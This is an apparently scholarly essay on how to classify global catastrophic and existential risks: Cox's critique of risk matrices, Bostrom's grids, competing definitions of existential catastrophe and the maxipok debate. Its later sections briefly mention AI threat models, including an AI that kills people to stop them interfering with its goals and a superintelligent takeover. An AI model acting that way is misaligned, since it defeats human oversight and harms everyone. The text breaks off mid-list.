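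The mathematics assumes that risk equals probability times impact. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the project management blog Eight to Late, puts both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. A two-by-two matrix that divides each scale at 0.5 would rate a hazard with a probability of 0.9 and an impact of 0.45 as medium, because its impact is low. It would rate a hazard with both values at 0.55 as high, although that hazard's risk is only 0.30 and the first hazard's is about 0.41.

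The trouble comes from the shape of the cells. If one draws a line through all the points with the same risk, the line curves downwards as impact increases, while the borders of the cells are horizontal and vertical. No choice of borders can make the two match. Cox therefore asked what a matrix coloured green, yellow and red could still get right, and set three requirements:

- **Weak consistency:** every hazard in a red cell is a larger risk than every hazard in a green cell.
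- **Betweenness:** a hazard whose probability and impact both rise gradually cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks have the same colour, as far as possible, at least at the red and green extremes.

Under these modest requirements, all the cells in the lowest row and the lowest column must be green, and none in the next row or column can be red. A three-by-three matrix with three colours therefore has only one permitted colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A four-by-four matrix also has only one. In the three-by-three matrix, the colours guarantee the right order only when one hazard is red and the other is green, which is true of about 12% of random pairs if hazards are spread evenly over the matrix.

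The rule for the lowest row is a problem for classifying extinction risks, because it makes any event in the lowest band of probability green, even one that would kill everyone. Risk A would be green on any matrix that followed the rule and included one in a million in its bottom row. The military matrix in MIL-STD-882C does not follow the rule. It rates an improbable catastrophe medium and a "remote" one, in the next row up, high.

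A reader of the blog who worked on human spaceflight objected to the formula itself. He argued that probability and impact are both uncertain, so analysts should treat each as a range of possible values and cannot simply multiply two numbers. The blog's author agreed but replied that many people do use the simple formula, and that Cox's theorem applies to them.

Krisper repeats an example from Cox using the military matrix. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent. The one-ounce spill is rated medium because its severity is negligible, and the ten-pound spill is rated high because its severity is marginal or critical. Over a week, however, the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one. The ranking is wrong if damage depends on the total fuel leaked, though it might be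 right if the ground can absorb an ounce at a time but not ten pounds at once.

Cox's harshest result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse hazards tend to be rarer. Tossing a coin would then rank the hazards better. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the case he used, in which frequency equals a fixed number minus severity. If that number is 0.75, a hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65 and a risk of 0.065. A two-by-two matrix divided at 0.5 rates it medium. A hazard with a severity of 0.3 has a frequency of 0.45 and a risk of 0.135, about twice as large, but the matrix rates it low. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

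### Replies to Cox

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on twelve infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions, using figures from 1987 to 1996. They included HIV, which was very severe but very rare in donated blood, and Epstein-Barr virus, which was common and much milder. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. The low-risk category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, as Cox's work would suggest, but the matrix ranked the medium risks above the low ones.

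The researchers produced the error that Cox predicted only after adding four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix then rated two invented hazards medium, although their risks were smaller than that of a real virus it rated low. This confirms that the error can occur under fairly realistic conditions, but gives little indication of how often it does. The researchers had also assigned the severity scores by judgement, so even the "correct" ranking was partly subjective.

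They concluded that organisations should keep using risk matrices to start discussions but should not decide by the ratings alone. They also reported E. S. Levine's proposal to use logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. These axes separate risks that an ordinary scale would put in one cell.

Vatanpour and colleagues consider Ball and Watt's *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013) the most complete account of the practical problems. Ball and Watt accept that matrices can rank risks wrongly, but their more basic objection is to treating the colours as decisions, because the best way to spend money depends on far more than likelihood and consequence.

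Many users have not adopted even Cox's minimum requirements. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reports on a review of papers in its field. Most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones.

### What applies to the scope and severity grids

Cox's results are about tables that rate risks by probability and impact. Some of these results also apply to Bostrom's grids, which have no probability axis. Others apply only if people use the grids in a particular way.

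| Problem with risk matrices | Does it affect a scope and severity grid? |
|---|---|
| **Cannot rank risks in the same cell** | Yes |
| **Range compression** | Yes, especially in the local row |
| **Can rate the smaller risk higher** | Only if someone rates or shades the cells |
| **Can be worse than random when worse hazards are rarer** | Only if someone uses the grid as a list of priorities |
| **Poor basis for allocating money** | Yes |
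| **Different users can classify the same risk differently** | Yes |

In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković shaded four cells of their grid and described them as the "high-severity" corner. A pandemic that killed a million people across the world would be global and endurable, so it would fall in a shaded cell. A genocide that killed five million would be local and terminal, so it would fall in an unshaded one. The shading therefore ranks the less deadly event higher, which is much the same error as in Cox's matrices, which use probability and impact instead of scope and severity. Without the shading, the grid would not rank either cell above the other.

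Negative correlation between probability and harm becomes a problem when people work down from the top corner. The worst disasters tend to be the rarest, partly because, as Vatanpour and colleagues note, risk management has made serious accidents less common. If probability falls faster than harm rises, the top corner contains the smallest expected losses, and someone who starts there will address the risks in the wrong order. Whether probability falls faster depends on how one measures harm, as A and B illustrate.

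Users can also disagree about where a risk belongs on a grid. Cox argues that nobody can objectively categorize the severity of a hazard with uncertain consequences, so one analyst might classify a war by its most likely outcome and another by its worst.

Much of this criticism is that the diagram lacks precision, which Bostrom and Ćirković did not claim for it. They called it a "qualitative diagram", said that its variables characterise a risk "roughly", and began their book by admitting that "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. A rough diagram can be useful for noticing that a stolen car and human extinction differ in both scope and severity, and Torres's mutation does not make it less useful for that. This defence is weaker when someone cites a risk's place in the top corner as a reason to fund work on it, because a funding decision requires the probabilities and values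 that the diagram leaves out.

Drawing the grids better might prevent some misreadings. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Matrices did not always communicate risks better than plain text, but people understood them better when the labels showed that the steps on a scale were unequal. There was weaker evidence that making the cells progressively larger also helped. The experiments did not test Bostrom's grids, but the steps in those grids are extremely unequal. The step from one person to a local group may be a factor of ten or a hundred million, yet the rows are the same height.

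Krisper would abandon matrices. Analysts would instead estimate a range for each quantity, run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and plot the chance of losing more than any given amount. This method can also leave out an important factor, as Krisper concedes, but unlike a single matrix cell, it can represent uncertainty.

Bostrom and Ćirković agree that more rigorous methods are preferable where available. Craters and telescope surveys provide plenty of data on asteroids, but Bostrom and Ćirković know of no rigorous way to calculate the probability of a serious biological terrorist attack within ten years. They warn that studying only the measurable risks would mean ignoring many of the largest ones. Krisper's method does not strictly need such data, since an analyst can enter a wide range based on judgement. For risks like A and B, however, the analyst would also have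 to decide how many future lives to count, and more data on disasters would not settle that.

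## Is existential catastrophe a class of its own?

The existential cell outranks every other cell on Bostrom's three grids, so it matters which events belong in it. Bostrom requires a permanent and drastic loss of potential, but he does not say how large a loss must be to count as drastic or how anyone could tell that it is permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares four definitions, based on extinction, the value actually lost, the expected value lost, and lost potential. Cases in which a dictatorship takes over the world are a problem for all four.

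### Drawing the line at extinction

Extinction looks like the clearest boundary. Greaves places it much as Bostrom did in 2013, at the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" rather than of one biological species. Greaves's wording adds "sentient" to Bostrom's, so unconscious machines that outlived humanity would not count as survivors. However, Greaves sees no catastrophe if such machines went on to create many other beings with good lives.

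This definition leaves out disasters that humanity survives in a ruined state. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. After thousands of years, a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although the regime had done most of the damage long before.

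Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" in *The Precipice* (2020), and sorted the possibilities into three types. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes the book at length.

| Ord's type | What happens | Closest class in Bostrom's 2013 paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | Humanity dies out before fulfilling its potential | Human extinction |
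| **Unrecoverable collapse** | People survive but never rebuild civilisation | Permanent stagnation |
| **Unrecoverable dystopia** | Civilisation continues in a form that achieves very little of what it could have | Flawed realisation, and some permanent stagnation |

The inhabitants of an unrecoverable dystopia need not hate it. Ord's examples include a world that forever fails to recognise some serious injustice, and one where people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. Keeping civilisation as it is now forever could also qualify, if much better futures had been possible. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may suffer no immediate harm but loses most of what adult life could have offered.

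Ord leaves the threshold vague, though he adds that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A 60% loss would fit the first half of that phrase but not the second. Greaves suggests a threshold of 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The Clarifying post calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes". The main dispute about the class became whether these losses deserve less attention.

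### A dictatorship that might not last

Under Greaves's next definition, an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

Suppose a regime uses AI to take over the world and seems certain to last forever. Most people living under it would call the takeover an existential catastrophe. But if the regime collapsed after fifty years and humanity recovered, they would have been wrong under this definition. A tyranny's row on the 2013 grid also depends on how long it lasts, so nobody alive at the time could know where to place the takeover. People could still estimate the risk, and a 99% chance that the regime would be permanent would be an excellent reason to prevent the takeover.

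The definition also includes some innocent acts. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the timing of other people's lives, and so which children they later have. If a descendant of one of those children became a permanent world dictator, helping the stranger would have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not harmful, because nobody could have predicted the dictator and refusing to help might just as easily have led to one.

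One way to exclude the road crossing is to count only the harm contained in the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami. That would also exclude extinction, because most of its harm is the loss of the centuries that would have followed. Another way is to require that the loss be reasonably predictable, but Greaves thinks that anyone who adds that requirement might as well use expected value.

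### Expected value and bad news

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed this in 2015. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever people care about. Their motivating example is a world dictatorship that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Under Bostrom's definition, it seems wrong not to count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, but odd to count it if humanity later escapes, because the loss was not permanent.

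Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 100. A dictatorship then takes over, with a 1% chance that people overthrow it and fully recover, and a future in which it lasts forever is worth nothing. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe whatever happens later. If the regime then crushes the last resistance, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys all the expected value that was left. Both events are in the same class, even though the first destroys 99 times as much expected value as the second.

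If the resistance wins instead, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They think the origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe.

Greaves makes the definition more exact. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

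where E(now) is the present expected value, E(C) is the expected value if C happens, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity goes extinct at once without pain. The number α is the fraction that counts as large, such as 0.5 or 0.9. In the example, the takeover costs 99 and extinction would cost 100, so the takeover qualifies at either level.

It is unclear what "if C happens" means in the formula. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself permanent, a fact known only to its inner circle. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If they think they have a 90% chance of success, they estimate the expected value of the future at 90. When they learn the truth, their estimate falls to 0. By the formula, the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe, although the real one happened when the regime took power.

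Readers of the 2015 report *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* made the same objection when discussing it. One said that, under its definition, people could keep expected value high by never looking into existential risks. The reply was that the definition uses objective probabilities, roughly those a well-informed observer would assign, so learning bad news is not itself the catastrophe.

Greaves prefers to keep probabilities based on the evaluator's evidence and change how the calculation uses them. She asks what the discovery would cause instead of what it would be evidence for, an operation called counterfactual imaging. Learning about the regime's power would not increase it, so the chance of overthrow stays at 90% and the discovery no longer counts as an existential catastrophe. The takeover still does, because it causes the loss.

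Greaves requires a permanent loss of expected value in order to exclude another case from existential catastrophe. In this case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss could equal that from extinction. The 2013 grid would also place this case outside the existential cell, because the harm is hellish but not pan-generational in scope. "Permanent" in Greaves's condition has to mean that prospects worsen for every later period, as judged when the event happens. If it meant that the loss was never in fact reversed, the problem of the fifty-year dictatorship would return.

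### What "potential" adds

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, and "potential" could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not reduce humanity's potential, because the best future could still happen. Even extinction might not reduce it, because physics allows an extremely small chance that random fluctuations would reassemble everyone.

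"Potential" could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. Greaves rejects this reading because many of the worst scenarios are dangerous because nobody expects humanity to act that way. The remaining option is to weight each possible future by its probability, but this makes potential the same as expected value, so she would drop the word from the definition.

Here is how the different definitions classify a takeover with a 1% chance of later recovery:

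| Definition | If the regime never falls | If it falls after fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| **Premature extinction** | Not existential | Not existential |
| **Value actually lost** | Existential | Not existential |
| **Expected value lost** | Existential | Existential |
| **Best possible future lost** | Not existential | Not existential |

Expected value gives the most useful answer for people deciding whether to prevent the takeover, because it does not require information they cannot have. However, they may disagree about the probabilities and values used to calculate it. In the discussion of the 2015 report, one commenter preferred to keep "potential" for everyday use because it works across many value systems and is easier to apply.

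### Definitions without value judgements

Greaves also considers purely descriptive definitions, which contain no words like "value" or "desirable". Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that such definitions might suit scientific settings that discourage explicit value judgements, and might let people with different values at least agree on which events they are discussing.

She is not convinced, because scientists can study a nuclear winter or an AI-enabled dictatorship without first deciding whether it is existential. A descriptive definition also does not remove disagreement about values, because people who agree on which events are existential catastrophes may still disagree about how bad they are. The only purely descriptive definitions she finds are based on extinction, and these leave out collapse and dystopia.

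She does see a use for adding descriptive conditions, such as permanence, to a definition based on value, because they direct attention to the cases that seem most important in practice. The drawback is that whoever chooses the conditions builds in their own beliefs about which cases are most important, and someone with different beliefs might choose different conditions.

*Democratising Risk* recommends separating the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of human extinction. This is feasible for questions such as how many people a famine would kill, but much harder for Ord's dystopias. A researcher cannot identify a world that wastes most of its potential without some idea of what a good world would contain.

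### A difference in kind or in degree

Bostrom sets existential catastrophes apart mainly because they would destroy the future, and with it far more value than any other disaster. That difference is very large, but it is one of degree. Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that someone who maximises expected utility has no special rule for catastrophes, and gives an outcome just beyond a threshold almost the same weight as one just short of it. Such a person would accept a small enough risk of human extinction in return for a 0.1% rise in world income. Some people find that unacceptable, though Stefánsson notes that they might cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries some risk of death.

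The impossibility of learning by trial and error is a better candidate for a difference in kind, but it does not match the cell's boundary either. A world constitution that made life 5% worse forever would also be impossible to correct, but a 5% loss is not drastic enough to belong in the cell.

Even the size of the gap depends on how fully survivors are assumed to recover. In comparing two nuclear wars, Parfit assumes that the last 1% of humanity could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, accept the argument's ethics but dispute the assumption that population returns to its former path after any disaster short of extinction. If a war left the population a quarter smaller in every later century, it would eliminate a quarter of all future lives. Extinction would still be worse, but it would eliminate only four times as many.

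### The case against maxipok

If existential catastrophes differ from other catastrophes only in degree, putting them in a separate class is most useful when few outcomes fall near the boundary. Bostrom similarly thinks the concept of existential catastrophe works best if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few plausible ones in between.

*A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) argues that the enormous value of the future does not favour reducing existential risk over other ways of improving humanity's long-term path. *Beyond Existential Risk* (William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) develops this objection into an argument against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

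In the main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Under Maxipok, the world should accept the government. But if a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0, accepting has an expected value of 95 and refusing has one of 99.

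They separate the two effects with a formula:

Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action under consideration, and b marks doing nothing useful. The government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 by reducing existential risk and loses 1 × 5 = 5 by making the future worse, a net loss of 4. With these values, accepting this trade-off would be right only if the original risk of extinction were above 5%.

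Maxipok would still be a good guide if such cases were rare. They would be rare if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three defences of it.

Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or avoid any argument that could change their mind. Very rich people might spend most of their wealth on moral causes and still choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

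Value may have an upper limit. Perhaps a hundred billion free and happy people living in peace would already be nearly as good as anything could be. Most surviving civilisations might then come close to the limit, which would support maxipok. But it is much less plausible that suffering has such a limit, since a hell ten times larger seems many times worse. If the good is limited and the bad is not, even a minuscule chance of a hellish future could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would undermine this defence of maxipok.

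If the best use of matter and energy is more than a thousand times as good as other likely uses, any civilisation that chooses something else is close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best use is that much better. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but nobody knows whether human experience indicates what future minds could feel.

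Even if the best things are that valuable, different groups may divide up the universe. If half of them used their resources in the best way and the other half wasted theirs, the future would have about half its possible value. A slight change in who controls what could then make the future slightly better or worse, without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe.

This argument requires that such changes last. If the effects of everything except extinction eventually faded, the right aim would be to ensure that civilisation survives, which is narrower than maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi think that permanent arrangements are at least as likely as extinction this century. Artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. Groups that settled distant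 star systems might also be able to defend them forever.

They therefore propose a wider class, "grand challenges", for events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These might include settling the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for dividing up space. The new boundary is as arbitrary as the old one, but far fewer important decisions fall below it.

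### Replies on behalf of the rule

Several readers defended maxipok in the comments on *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's forum summary of their paper. One argued that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only give good answers more or less often than the alternatives, and Bostrom claims no more than this for maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the much stronger claim that, in the most important decisions, any near-best action must also be near-best at reducing existential risk. The world government example shows that maxipok has exceptions, but its figures of 1% and 5% are invented, so it does not show that exceptions are common.

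The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. Most bad constitutions or divisions of space would then themselves be existential catastrophes. If so, much of the practical disagreement disappears, since someone following maxipok would already be working to prevent them. But nobody has good evidence for the 10% figure.

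Another commenter thought that dividing the universe among a vast number of independent groups might support Dichotomy. The good and bad groups would average out, so the total would be hard to change except by preventing extinction before the division. This works if the groups' values are unrelated, but if most groups inherit their values from a few societies on Earth, changing those societies could change the average.

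There is also a political argument for maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should shape the future. This is probably the best reason for governments to keep existential catastrophe as a separate category even if outcomes form a continuum. The argument is less persuasive for a researcher or a charity, which can work on the rights of digital minds without an agreement between the great powers.

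### If future people count for little

Much of this dispute assumes that future people matter a great deal. If only people now alive count, an event that kills all 8 billion of them is only slightly worse than one that kills 99%. The difference is 80 million deaths, which is terrible but gives no reason for a separate class based on size.

Giving future lives even a very small weight changes this for anyone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ and adds lives together.

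Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines what follows if only existing people count. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without it. Suppose a person has 40 years left and superintelligence would give them 1,000 if it went well. If only expected years of life matter, they should accept a risk of immediate death of up to 96%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Maxipok would rule out that gamble if waiting made a good outcome more likely. In a reply to readers of the paper, Bostrom said that he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that only existing people count, though it might form part of a more plausible one.

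People who leave only those who will never exist out of moral consideration can still count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Greaves similarly argues that anyone who doubts that extinction is enormously bad may still need a category for the worst possible futures, but cannot use extinction as the standard for what belongs in it.

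## Classifying risks by cause and vulnerability instead of severity

The 2013 grid sorts risks by outcome, so an asteroid that killed everyone and a dictatorship that lasted forever would both fall in its existential cell. A government that wants to prevent such outcomes also needs to know their causes, since a telescope would help against the asteroid but not the dictatorship. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, criticize Bostrom's typology for giving little guidance on how to tell the risks in that cell apart. Their classification is one of three from 2018 to 2020 that sort risks by cause.

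### Systems, spread and failures

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, divide a catastrophe into three parts:

- **Critical system:** something humanity needs in order to survive in its current form, such as the water cycle, the organs of the body or the food supply.
- **Global spread mechanism:** the way damage reaches most of the world's people, for example through the air, transport networks or something that copies itself, like a virus or a computer worm.
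- **Prevention and mitigation failure:** the reason nobody stopped it, from one person's carelessness to a lack of cooperation between countries.

In their example, an asteroid hits because nobody has the technology to deflect it. Dust spreads around the planet and blocks the sunlight, and the food system fails.

Avin and colleagues also put eight scenarios in a table that crosses critical systems with spread mechanisms. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars overlap in the table because all three could darken the sky and ruin harvests. Bostrom and Ćirković noticed this resemblance in 2008, but their grid had no place to record it. Ways of producing food without sunlight look like a better investment when planners consider the three dangers together. Avin and colleagues add that a measure useful against several risks is not automatically a priority, since probability, effectiveness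 and cost also matter.

### One pandemic in two classifications

Suppose that a virus escapes from a research laboratory and kills 200 million people in three years, and that the world then recovers. On the 2008 grid, this pandemic goes in the global, endurable cell with the Spanish flu. It counts as a global catastrophe under Bostrom and Ćirković's marker of 10 million deaths but not under the 10% rule, because it kills about 2.4% of humanity.

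| | 2008 grid | Avin and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of humanity affected** | A large part | Only that the harm spreads globally |
| **Chance of recovery** | Humanity can recover | Not recorded |
| **What breaks down** | Not recorded | The human body, and perhaps health services |
| **How it spreads** | Not recorded | The virus copies itself and travels by air, water and transport networks |
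| **Why nobody stopped it** | Not recorded | Unskilled staff, bad incentives or too few people at the laboratory, and weak international monitoring |
| **Probability** | Not recorded | Not recorded |

A virus that escaped from a laboratory would occupy the same cell of the grid as the same virus spread from farm animals because a government spent too little on veterinary surveillance. A planner who used only the grid would have no reason to treat the two cases differently, although the first calls for laboratory inspectors and the second for vets.

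This scheme does not show how severe a catastrophe would be. A virus that killed 4 billion people could have the same entries as one that killed 200 million, if both escaped and spread in the same way. A planner would know which laboratories to inspect, but not whether to prepare for a few bad years or for the collapse of most governments.

Avin and colleagues describe the failures behind a laboratory escape but do not draw a full table with all three parts, because every scenario would split into many finer ones. Without that table, the scheme is less useful as a quick reference. It works better as a checklist for a danger already chosen for study, and as a guide to which specialists to consult.

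### Slow routes to collapse

Liu and colleagues borrow a formula from disaster research:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and putting those buildings in an earthquake zone creates exposure. In the paper's words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". The paper treats risk as the product of the three factors. It gives no units, so nobody can calculate the product, but the formula expresses the idea that removing any one factor removes the risk. For example, an earthquake in an empty desert kills nobody. Some hazards are so large that the other factors hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the region of space around the Earth uninhabitable.

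Liu and colleagues think the field has concentrated too much on hazards. They sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them, partly using ideas from law:

| Type | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Ontological** | Simply existing | People need food, water and air almost constantly |
| **Passive** | Omission | No working defence against asteroids |
| **Active** | Negligence | Worldwide dependence on a few staple crops |
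| **Intentional** | A deliberate choice | Nuclear forces ready to launch on a warning that might be false |

The nuclear example is an intentional vulnerability because governments accept some danger of accidental war in return for a more convincing deterrent. Law and policy can do little about the human need for air, but much more about launch procedures. The categories can overlap, and Liu and colleagues list AI as both an intentional vulnerability and an indirect form of exposure.

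"Governing Boring Apocalypses" describes existential catastrophes that do not need a spectacular hazard. A society might exhaust its fisheries, cut down its forests and lose trust in its institutions over several decades. A crop failure that it could once have absorbed might then cause it to collapse. On Bostrom's grid, that crop failure would look like a local, endurable harm.

The evidence comes from past civilisations, some of which fell quite suddenly after long periods of strain. People elsewhere carried on after those collapses, but Liu and colleagues argue that formerly separate civilisations have now merged, so a failure could spread everywhere. This is a good reason to worry about a worldwide collapse, but it does not show that the survivors could never rebuild.

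They also warn that a technical fix for one hazard can create a false sense of security. Defeating pandemics would be a historic achievement, but it would mean little if social strife or ecosystem collapse destroyed civilisation a few decades later.

### Origin, scaling and endgame

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) groups defences by the stage of a disaster at which they act. Prevention can stop a disaster from starting, response can stop it from becoming global, and resilience can keep humanity going afterwards. An event that gets past all three defences moves up the rows of Bostrom's grid, from a local harm to a pan-generational one.

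Each risk therefore has an origin, a way of scaling up and an endgame, which is how it finally reaches everyone or makes long-term survival impossible. These are their five examples:

| Risk | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terrorists release an engineered virus** | Malicious | Cascading, through many small steps | Vector: people carry it everywhere |
| **An asteroid causes a long winter** | Natural | Large from the start | Habitat: crops cannot grow |
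| **A false alarm starts a nuclear war and a nuclear winter** | Accident | Leverage: a few people can do enormous damage | Habitat |
| **A conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers** | Conflict | Leverage | Capability: survivors cannot withstand the next disaster |
| **An AI learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals** | Unseen | Leverage | Agency: something deliberately tries to reach everyone |

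The two nuclear wars involve the same weapons but require different precautions. Better warning systems might prevent the accidental war, while diplomacy is more useful against the other.

The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%, then p is 0.02%. Halving any of the three halves p, so reducing e by half a percentage point does as much good as reducing c by five points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how easily people can halve each number. For a very large asteroid, g is close to 100% and hard to change, so money should go to deflecting the asteroid and storing food. For most other risks, the cheap improvements to any one defence eventually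 run out, and a big enough budget should cover all three.

This calculation leaves out interactions between the defences. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the virus but also delay a treatment. Disasters can interact too. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened in Tenerife after a terrorist attack at another airport diverted planes there. The congestion stopped them from using separate taxiing routes, and two collided on the runway.

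Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factor" for conditions, such as regional wars or bad global governance, that weaken defences against many dangers. A regional war counts as local on Bostrom's grid, even if it destroys the cooperation needed to contain the next pandemic. But the scheme Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose covers only extinction, so a permanent tyranny that never led to extinction would have no endgame in it.

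### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that such alternatives had changed little and that the field still relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism with two moral views. One is total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being. The other is strong longtermism, which holds that in at least some situations people should choose whatever is best for the far future.

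Few people hold all three views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Bostrom puts a billion years of sustainable, equal life without major technological progress in the same class as extinction, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

Cremer and Kemp find Ord's broader definition no easier to use. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what its potential is. They object that nobody can identify threats to that potential without first having some idea of what it includes. Because the thresholds are vague, two analysts could also apply the same definition and reach different answers.

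Cremer and Kemp also think that distinguishing global catastrophic risks from existential risks requires knowledge nobody has. Economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, and it is unclear from history whether a single catastrophe can permanently change humanity's path. They would ask how much climate change raises the probability of extinction, and by what routes, instead of whether it is an existential risk.

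One example is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying does not appear to pose a direct risk of global catastrophe. But if a war or a volcanic eruption stopped it for long enough, the warming it had been offsetting would return very quickly. A list of separate hazards would probably omit this combination.

Cremer and Kemp consider a reply to their argument, which is that almost everyone agrees some futures, such as a nuclear winter, are terrible. They accept that most moral views oppose extinction, but expect much less agreement about which other futures to prevent. This difference is a strong argument for studying extinction separately, but it doesn't show that the wider category is useless. People who disagree about the ideal society may still agree that a permanent global tyranny would be a disaster.

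Cremer and Kemp credit Bostrom for stating his values openly, because readers can more easily reject assumptions they can see. They worry more about abstract definitions that appear neutral.

The two sides also disagree about speculative dangers. Cremer and Kemp say that a field looking for one hazard that could kill everyone will end up writing science fiction, and they suggest a plausibility threshold. Bostrom and Ćirković, by contrast, warn against studying only measurable risks. Both warnings are reasonable, but Cremer and Kemp do not say where to set the threshold, and most of the hard cases depend on where it is set.

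Their call for more democratic methods met a different objection. Critics argued that funding by consensus would rule out projects with a small chance of very large success and make it harder to find causes that most people neglect. This may be right about grants, but it does not rebut the complaints about definitions.

By May 2021, Liu and colleagues' paper had 24 citations, while Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013, which had been out for much longer, had 1,046 between them. When Beard and Hobson reprinted Liu and colleagues' paper in 2024, their anthology described its approach to vulnerability and exposure as widely adopted.

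### Decisive and accumulative risks from AI

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that many harms that a grid would class as local and endurable can add up to an existential one. She points out that people usually separate the social risks of AI, such as disinformation and lost jobs, from existential risks by scope and severity. This makes it easy to overlook how the first might lead to the second.

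A decisive risk from AI is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh describes the process in four steps:

1. AI systems cause limited failures, such as trading errors or data breaches.
2. The effects spread through links between the economy, politics and the military.
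3. Feedback makes them worse. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.
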